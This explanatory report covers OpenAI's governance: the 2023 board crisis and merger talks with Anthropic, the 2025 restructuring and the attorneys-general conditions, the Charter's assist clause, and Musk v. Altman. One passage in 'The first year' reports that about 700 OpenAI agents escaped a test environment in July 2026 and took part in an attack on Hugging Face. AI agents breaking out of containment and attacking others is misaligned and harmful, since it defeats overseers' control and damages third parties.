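Sutskever gave the fullest account of the merger talks in his deposition. He said they took place on Saturday, November 18, or possibly the next day. Toner told the other directors on a call that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what these were. He said the talks lasted "extremely briefly".

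He testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea because he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was the most supportive.

After the deposition came out, Toner called this account false in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. She said she was not the one who had made the call happen, and she disputed Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' views. It is also unclear which side approached the other first. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had started the conversation, though he attributed the proposal itself to Anthropic. But Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, cited a person with direct knowledge who said the board had approached Amodei.

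Sutskever testified under oath, but his memory of the episode was patchy and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Toner was not under oath when she posted her denial, but it concerned her own conduct, which she was well placed to know about. The safest conclusion is that directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger, but nobody has yet established who proposed it or how much support it had.

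The talks look like an attempt to carry out the assist clause because they could have led to a merger with Anthropic, a laboratory known for its concern with safety. OpenAI would have stopped competing with Anthropic and put its staff and computers under Anthropic's leaders. Amodei had also been the clause's main defender at OpenAI.

The circumstances, however, do not fit the clause. In his testimony about the talks, Sutskever did not mention the Charter or predict how close Anthropic was to AGI. The board had dismissed Altman for a different reason and needed someone to run a company whose staff were threatening to leave. A merger would have brought in experienced leaders who had once worked at OpenAI. The talks were probably an attempt to rescue OpenAI, though directors who took the Charter seriously may have found Anthropic a more acceptable partner than an ordinary technology company.

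An agreement in principle would still have left the board with serious problems. Microsoft could probably have used the approval rights it obtained in 2019 to block the merger. Competition authorities would have had to review it, which could have taken months. And employees who were ready to resign over Altman's removal had little reason to stay and work for a competitor's chief executive.

### What the board's power was worth

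On paper, OpenAI's board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking or notifying investors. Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board, as Wetter put it. The board dismissed Sam Altman, then agreed four days later to reinstate him.

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work there. An engineer due to receive, say, $3 million of OpenAI shares over the next few years would lose them if she resigned, so without another offer she would probably think hard before following Altman. If Microsoft matched the shares, she would lose nothing by leaving, while staying at a company that her colleagues were abandoning could leave her with very little. Microsoft's offer to hire employees therefore made their threat to resign much more credible, even though Nadella would have preferred not to hire them.

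Microsoft also influenced who would sit on the next board. When Altman asked about one candidate, Nadella wrote "No". Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Microsoft, the largest investor, was commenting on candidates before the public knew their names, even though the nonprofit's directors are supposed to put the mission ahead of investors.

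As Sutskever remembered it, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. The Charter partly supports her view, because it allows OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping others build safe AGI. But if OpenAI had collapsed that week, its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft or competitors without any agreement about safety. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

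A decision to assist a rival would be harder for employees to accept than Altman's dismissal was, because they would lose money on their shares and their own project would end. A board might still handle it better than the directors did in 2023, when they gave staff one vague sentence of explanation and little chance to prepare. More employees would probably cooperate if the directors had published a forecast of the rival's progress, explained the Charter's promise to staff well in advance and agreed on compensation for their shares. Some employees had joined because of OpenAI's safety commitments and might have resigned if the company broke those commitments.

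If OpenAI halted its research to assist a rival, even with a well-prepared board, Microsoft could hire the researchers who disagreed and continue the work using its licence to OpenAI's models. In 2023 its contract with OpenAI may have made this difficult. Since October 2025 Microsoft has had the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, so OpenAI could stop without reducing the number of competing laboratories.

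## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the state attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that kept the Foundation in control and put the mission ahead of profit in decisions about safety. OpenAI also agreed to publish the Charter, but the assist clause did not become a legal duty of the new company.

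### Why investors wanted a conventional company

According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit, where investors could own shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI told a federal court that ordinary shares attracted investors and staff, and that every significant competitor could offer them.

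That December OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the whole business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that under its old structure the board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general, quotes another reason OpenAI later gave for dropping the profit caps. OpenAI said the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. The assist clause rests on a similar assumption, that one project pulls ahead and the others can help it. OpenAI did not say whether it thought the clause was out of date too.

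### The critics' letter

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking the two attorneys general to stop the plan. The signatories included three Nobel laureates, several law professors and ten former OpenAI employees.

They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. Directors of a Delaware charity have a special duty to advance its particular purpose, and a charity that exists to make AGI go well can do more by controlling a leading AI company than by giving money away. The letter compares the plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

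The nonprofit stood to lose a great deal of control. It owned the entity that managed the business, and the business's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit. So did investors' paperwork, such as OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Because the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, they could hold the whole business to the nonprofit's mission. Under the December plan, they would have supervised a charity that owned shares in a company it did not control.

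Not For Private Gain listed six safeguards at risk:

- the priority of the mission over profit;
- a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce;
- the caps on investors' profits;
- a board with a majority of independent directors;
- the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI built;
- the assist clause.

OpenAI had not said whether the new company would honour the clause. The critics warned that even if it promised to, it could easily abandon the promise for reasons unrelated to the mission.

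They also used the clause to answer an argument they expected from OpenAI, that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before a Chinese company did. If the aim was for an American company to build AGI first, they replied, the nonprofit could offer its chips, staff and technology to another American company or to the US government. They urged the attorneys general to ask OpenAI whether it believed other frontier AI companies were not aligned with its mission, and why. A written answer would have shown how OpenAI applies the Charter's "value-aligned" test to actual rivals.

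The letter's weak point is that it relies on nonprofit control. The nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within a week. The critics partly conceded this weakness, noting that the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards. They asked the attorneys general to make sure the board had enough independence, staff and information to resist such attempts.

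### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI changed its plan on May 5, 2025, and said the nonprofit would continue to control the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Altman (2025) wrote that the new plan would let OpenAI "continue to make rapid, safe progress" and that the nonprofit could do more as the company grew.

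Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. The company accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

Not For Private Gain argued in response to the revised plan that appointing directors does not give a charity control over their decisions. Directors of a PBC have the same balancing duty whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for choosing profit, their successors would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The critics therefore wanted the new company's certificate of incorporation to state that its directors' primary duty was to the mission and the Charter, and the attorneys general obtained part of this.

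### What became binding

The California Attorney General set out the state's conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dated October 27. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. On October 28, Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with largely matching conditions. OpenAI wrote some of the terms into OpenAI Group's certificate, which binds that company's directors directly. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares all three documents with the old structure.

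| Subject | What the documents require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation and needs its written approval to change it | The Foundation may approve a change |
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and can remove them | A two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
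| Safety and security | Directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | The public documents do not define these decisions precisely |
| Safety committee | A committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Unpublished documents set out its full powers |
| Notice | The Foundation must tell California's attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control or mission, or to a material cut in its special rights | The attorney general can review the change but has no veto |

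The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, not from its 26% stake in the company. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares. An attorney general who thought this betrayed the mission would have to persuade a court to stop it.

The duty on safety and security departs most from ordinary PBC law. If OpenAI's directors had to choose between a safety delay and $400 million, as in the earlier example, they could not count the money as a loss to stockholders. They could still argue that the mission needed the money, for instance to pay for safety research, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they were acting for the mission or under ordinary commercial pressure. The duty also doesn't expressly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

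The chair of the safety committee cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive. Zico Kolter is the first chair under these rules. OpenAI also agreed to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. It agreed to make some of the Foundation's directors available to California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.

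### Where this left the Charter

None of these documents makes the assist clause a legal duty of OpenAI Group. In California's memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The memorandum does not mention the assist clause. The Delaware Department of Justice described its condition a little more strongly, as requiring the company to use the Charter's principles. A lawyer in that office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". But according to Not For Private Gain, the certificate leaves out the promise to stop competing and assist, so the promise does not legally bind the company.

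An attorney general could still argue that a company that refused to consider the clause was not using the Charter's principles. OpenAI could answer that it promised California only to publish those principles, and that staying at the cutting edge is also one of them. When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, it counted this condition as met because the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website.

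The Charter had a stronger legal position before the restructuring, when the operating agreement ranked its principles above profit across the whole business. The Charter is also easier to change than OpenAI Group's mission, because the memorandum requires notice before a change to the mission but not to the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, without attaching the text, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would breach the memorandum by editing the page.

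### The shorter mission statement

The restructuring left the Foundation's legal mission unchanged, but its tax return soon seemed to show a different one. American charities must briefly describe their mission or main activities in their yearly return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they deserve their exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

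| Tax year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2018 | Dropped the wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it responsibly |
| 2022 | Added "safely", so that AI "safely benefits humanity" |
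| 2024 | Cut everything except the aim "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

In 2021, OpenAI stopped describing its work as helping others and began describing it as building AI itself, which fits awkwardly with the assist clause.

The 2024 change attracted more attention because the return became public in November 2025, just after the restructuring. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" had been in every earlier return. The texts she prints include the word only in 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier versions refer to safe AI technology. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at the Fletcher School, told readers of his essay that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if it was not in the mission.

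When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it said it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". It said both the wording and the approach had changed to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity.

OpenAI brought its tax return into line with its legal purpose, and did not delete safety from the purpose that the attorneys general enforce. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as amended in April 2020, already contained the short wording, which Not For Private Gain quoted months before the 2024 return came out. The articles also still rule out working for "the private gain of any person", which covers much of what the deleted phrase about financial return did. Ebrahim's concern remains reasonable, since a mission that names safety is easier to enforce than one that only implies it. But the new duty on safety decisions gives an attorney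 general a stronger basis for acting than a line in a tax return did.

### The first year

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control illusory when the attorneys general announced the deal. He saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 provided a little evidence. He said his committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or how long they were delayed.

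The committee may be too small to do more. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the critics' letters, worries that its four part-time directors may lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. He wants them to hire their own staff. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employed anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

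The hardest test of this arrangement came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents escaped the company's test environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the agent tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Whether to continue the tests looks like a decision in which only the mission should count. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings.

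Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 conditions that September. It judged that OpenAI had met five and had presumably met another eight, about which there was little public information. It judged that OpenAI might be breaking three, which require it to consider only the mission in safety decisions, give the Foundation enough resources, and have a majority of independent directors. OpenAI had partly met one, on protecting teenagers and others from harm, and the remaining three were uncertain or not yet due.

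One of the conditions not yet due required a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. In July OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies, Nubank and BNY, are OpenAI customers, to both boards. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone. The Foundation then had 11 directors, and all but Christiano and Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

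In October, critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, which concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It describes Christiano's appointment as more like a public relations move than proactive governance. His arrival during an uproar over safety makes that plausible, but an experienced safety researcher can be useful whatever the motive for appointing him. The overlap between the boards is the more serious complaint, because the nine people who serve on both would have to supervise themselves.

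The critics also accuse OpenAI of self-dealing, citing a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes. A company may lawfully do business with a firm that its directors part-own, especially if directors without a stake approve the deal. But such stakes make it harder to trust those directors with a decision that would shrink OpenAI's spending.

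*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the California and Delaware attorneys general had both reserved the right to seek a court's help. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said after the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but Not For Private Gain's September review listed no lawsuit by either office to enforce the conditions. The *OpenAI Report Card* says California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident.

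### If the Foundation decided that a rival qualified

If the Foundation's 11 directors concluded that a careful, well-intentioned rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, they could order little directly, because the Foundation no longer manages the business.

OpenAI's safety committee could halt the company's next release. That would reduce competition for customers, but OpenAI could keep training more powerful models in private. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, so it might claim the power to pause training as well. Outsiders cannot judge that claim without seeing the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

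The Foundation could try to provide the assistance itself. OpenAI Group must give it, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. Nobody has tested how far this power goes, but in principle the board could ask for 50 safety researchers and send them to the rival. It could not easily hand over a model's weights, because any access to intellectual property must preserve the property's value. OpenAI Group would also object that it had agreed to support the Foundation's own work, not a competitor's.

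A merger would need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. But OpenAI Group's board would have to negotiate the deal, and the Foundation's right to approve a merger doesn't let it demand one.

The Foundation's strongest power is to replace OpenAI Group's directors. If they refused to help the rival, the Foundation could remove them and appoint people who would halt training, sign an agreement and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. But nine of the 11 people making this decision are also directors of OpenAI Group, so they would be deciding whether to remove themselves. If those nine wanted to help the rival, they could already vote to do so as directors of OpenAI Group.

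Other stockholders could remove directors, but only slowly. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation held about 22% of the company after a funding round in March 2026. If each share carries one vote, investors would need about 86% of the remaining shares to reach the required two-thirds. They could then remove at most three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

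The nine directors who sit on both boards would owe different duties in each role. At the Foundation they must advance the mission. At OpenAI Group their duty depends on whether helping a rival is a safety decision. The Charter supports treating it as one, since the clause appears under "Long-term safety" and its stated purpose is to leave time for precautions. On that view the directors could not consider stockholders' losses. An investor would reply that lending computers or merging is a business transaction, so the directors must balance the mission against profit.

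Courts would probably defer to the directors either way, unless they had a personal conflict. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, so he might lose money if OpenAI stopped improving them. An investor could more easily use such ties to attack a business decision than a safety decision, where the certificate excludes financial interests. Directors who wanted to help a rival would therefore benefit from recording from the start why they considered it a safety matter.

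The Foundation would also lose money if OpenAI stopped competing. The critics estimated its stake at about $190 billion, so if stopping halved the company's value, the Foundation would have $95 billion less for its charitable work. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares didn't change, the company would then be worth about $5 trillion, which it would be unlikely to reach after it stopped competing. The directors' duty is to the mission and not to the size of the endowment, but they could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than helping the rival.

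If they concluded that the rival qualified and then did nothing, an attorney general could ask whether they had neglected the mission. The attorney general would first have to learn what they had concluded, and could ask at the agreed meetings. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to state in its first annual report whether it is still committed to the clause and what it has done to prepare to carry it out.

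## Musk v. Altman and what a court can enforce

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California in August 2024 to hold OpenAI to promises he says its founders made him. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk did not sue over the assist clause, but the judge's rulings on his claims help show what a plaintiff suing over it would have to prove.

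Musk's amended complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). He wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and OpenAI restored as a nonprofit research organisation. Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders reached trial, along with a claim against Microsoft that depended on one of those two.

### The founding agreement

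Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 without a written contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why there was no contract, Musk's lawyer said the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

To win his contract claim, Musk had to prove that a contract existed, that he had kept his side of it, that OpenAI had broken it, and that the breach had harmed him. He argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) listed several of them in a March ruling. In June 2015, Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered "Agree on all". In March 2016, Brockman set out the organisation's altruistic aims, and Musk answered "Sounds good". The founders clearly shared an aim, but these two exchanges don't settle what OpenAI would owe Musk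 if it changed its structure.

In May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's claim that the emails were an express contract, meaning one stated in words (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). She let him pursue an implied contract claim, which rests on the parties' conduct. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) explains, this meant only that his allegation was plausible. The judge later made him choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, and he dropped the contract claim in October 2025.

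### Breach of charitable trust

A charitable trust fit the facts better. In California, someone creates one by showing an intention to do so, handing over property and specifying a charitable purpose. The recipient must then use the property for that purpose. Musk did not have to show that he had bargained for anything in return.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers said it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

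OpenAI (2025) then asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. She denied the request on January 15 in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026).

Her ruling on standing differs sharply from the Delaware rule in the Howard Hughes case, under which only the attorney general could enforce the charity's purpose. Although OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, she applied California law because its charitable assets and main office were in California and it allegedly breached its duties there. A California court had already let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the University of California, Los Angeles, had failed to fill with a qualified person. The latest *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust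 law, also lists donors among those who may sue.

OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which take ownership of a gift and then consider the donor's advice on where to send it. OpenAI said he had therefore given up any legal interest. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk had advised the funds to support OpenAI and they had done so. A contrary rule, she wrote, would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

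This left the question of what Musk had given the money for. A gift to a hospital for its general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to support medical research can create one. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

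Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided that Musk could sue as a donor to a nonprofit AI laboratory, and future donors can use her reasoning. But other judges need not follow her, and no appeals court has ruled on the question, which The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes as still open.

### Unjust enrichment, fraud and Microsoft

To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that OpenAI and its leaders received a benefit at his expense and unjustly kept it. OpenAI objected that he had never expected payment for his gifts. Gonzalez Rogers held that the requirement to expect payment applies to people who provide services, and let the claim go to trial.

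She also allowed two fraud claims. Under California law, making a promise without intending to keep it may be fraud. In November 2017, around the time he and Altman were assuring Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", using "b-corp" to mean a benefit corporation. Few plaintiffs find evidence this direct, but Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial to simplify his case.

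The main claim against Microsoft was that it had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty. Musk had to show that Microsoft knew OpenAI's leaders were breaching their duty and gave them substantial help. Microsoft denied knowing of any breach. But in March 2018, after Altman shared plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In notes from October 2020, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something". The judge thought a jury could infer knowledge from this evidence, even though OpenAI had assured Microsoft in their contracts that OpenAI was not breaking any obligation to others.

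Two other claims against Microsoft ended in January. The claim that it had interfered with Musk's contract failed because he no longer argued that he had a contract, and the unjust enrichment claim failed because he had never given Microsoft anything.

### The trial and the verdict

Some evidence about what the founders intended helped Musk. In September 2017 he told the other founders he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Two months later, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

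Other evidence helped OpenAI. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he wanted a for-profit arm as long as he controlled it. According to The Next Web, Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk, did not corroborate his account of the founding commitments.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came without conditions (The Decoder, 2026) and that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). They also said the gifts were not specific enough to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

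The jury never had to choose between these accounts. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In principle, the period starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment.

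Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, and some evidence supported him. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new for-profit "should never expect a profit", although the cap on their total profits was above $250 billion. In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told him about the cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's assets into the for-profit.

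But Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit in August 2018, and Microsoft announced its investment in July 2019. In September 2020, 11 months before the earlier cut-off date, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". The statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had no reason to investigate.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge was not bound by their advisory verdict but adopted it the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the trust claim, according to a news report quoted in Atrios (2026), *Can They Both Lose*.

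The jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Nobody has decided whether Musk created a charitable trust, whether his gifts carried conditions, or whether OpenAI broke them. Musk says he lost on a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, says the jury confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives.

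Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the summer, International Business Times still described that appeal as a plan. His company xAI had brought an appeal by then, but in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. The law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law that the jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The appeals judges would instead review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings of fact, which they can overturn only for clear error. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove his case on the merits.

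### Who could sue over the assist clause

Suppose OpenAI's board concludes that a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, but decides to keep competing. Several people might want to sue, and the table shows the most each could realistically win.

| Legal theory | Plausible plaintiff | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The rival | Wasted costs, if OpenAI had agreed to negotiate |
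| Reliance on a promise | An employee who turned down a better-paid job | Money lost by relying on the promise |
| Charitable trust | A donor who gave because of the Charter | An order about how the charity uses the gift |
| Consumer deception | A subscriber or a public prosecutor | Refunds, penalties or a corrected statement |
| Securities law | A shareholder | Damages for a fall in the share price |
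| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

### The clause as a contract

The rival could argue that OpenAI made a firm public offer, because it wrote "we commit", stated its conditions, and left only the specifics for later.

The first difficulty is consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Musk could at least point to the $38 million he gave OpenAI. The rival has paid OpenAI nothing. It might argue that it took more care over safety to qualify for help, but OpenAI never asked for this in exchange, and the rival probably had its own reasons for being careful.

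The promise is also too indefinite. A judge has to be able to tell whether a company has broken a contract and what it owes. The Charter leaves the form of help to future agreements, so a court would probably see the clause as an agreement to agree, which courts normally refuse to enforce.

California law offers a limited way around this. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002), a state appeals court held that a company can be liable for breaking a contract to negotiate, but only for what the other side spent in reliance on it. Suppose OpenAI signs a letter agreeing to negotiate with the rival in good faith, the rival spends $2 million preparing to use OpenAI's data centres, and OpenAI walks away. The rival might recover the $2 million, but not the $5 billion of computing power it had hoped for. The Charter alone would not support this claim, because it is not a contract to negotiate.

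Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract made for their benefit, so the rival might also try to enforce the agreements that OpenAI's early investors and employees signed. But those agreements were apparently meant to protect OpenAI, and a court would be unlikely to let a competitor use them against it.

Even a precise contract could be void if it restrained competition. California generally prohibits contracts that stop anyone from carrying on a lawful business, though its Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses are judged by the rule of reason. OpenAI might therefore raise antitrust objections to avoid performing a contract with a rival, and the rival would have to answer them.

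### Employees and donors who relied on the promise

Under promissory estoppel, a court can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if the person who heard it reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. An employee has a better claim than the rival because OpenAI wanted staff to act on its commitments, as the former employees' brief suggests.

But the promise must be clear, and the employee must show that she joined because of it rather than for the salary or the research. She must also have lost money. Suppose she accepted $200,000 a year less than Google offered, stayed for three years, and received OpenAI shares now worth $5 million. The shares are worth more than the $600,000 she gave up in salary, so she is better off than if she had gone to Google. An employee who left early without shares would have a stronger claim.

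The employee could instead claim fraud if OpenAI never intended to keep the promise. In the leading California case, *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), which Gonzalez Rogers cited in Musk's case, a man moved across the country for a job because of his employer's false promises. The OpenAI employee would need evidence of the company's state of mind when it recruited her, such as notes like Brockman's. OpenAI may have been sincere in 2018 and changed its mind later, which would not be fraud.

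A donor would have to show that a gift was specifically for the purpose described in the Charter. Musk may be one of the few people who could try. He approved the draft Charter and kept paying for OpenAI's office until September 2020, including just under $10 million after he left the board. His earlier defeat would not necessarily prevent such a lawsuit, because the deadline to sue over a breach could hardly pass before the breach happened.

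Musk would still face a serious obstacle, because neither of the two conditions on his gifts that he named in his lawsuit was about helping rivals. A payment for office space is also unlikely to create a trust over a company's research strategy. If he succeeded, a court could tell the charity how to use his gift or its value, but $10 million is a very small part of what OpenAI now controls.

### Customers and investors

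A subscriber could argue that she chose OpenAI because it presented itself as a company that would put safety before winning. California law prohibits misleading advertising, and public prosecutors can seek penalties for it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices. But private plaintiffs must have lost money because of the statement, which would be hard to prove since hardly anyone reads the Charter before paying for ChatGPT.

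Musk's own false advertising claim failed for a related reason. Gonzalez Rogers found that he could not have relied on OpenAI's public statements of December 2015, because he had agreed to fund the project six months earlier and had helped write them. She did accept, at that stage of the case, that the promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit were more than puffery, the vague boasting that the law ignores. OpenAI could still argue that the assist clause describes its future plans, not its product.

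If a prosecutor did win, OpenAI could comply with an order to stop misleading customers simply by deleting the clause.

Shareholders may be unable to claim damages if OpenAI breaks a promise to help a rival. Federal law prohibits companies from misleading investors about matters important enough to affect whether they buy or sell shares, but a shareholder must have suffered a loss to claim damages. Breaking the promise is more likely to raise OpenAI's share price than lower it, so even investors who wanted the company to keep its word may not have suffered a loss.

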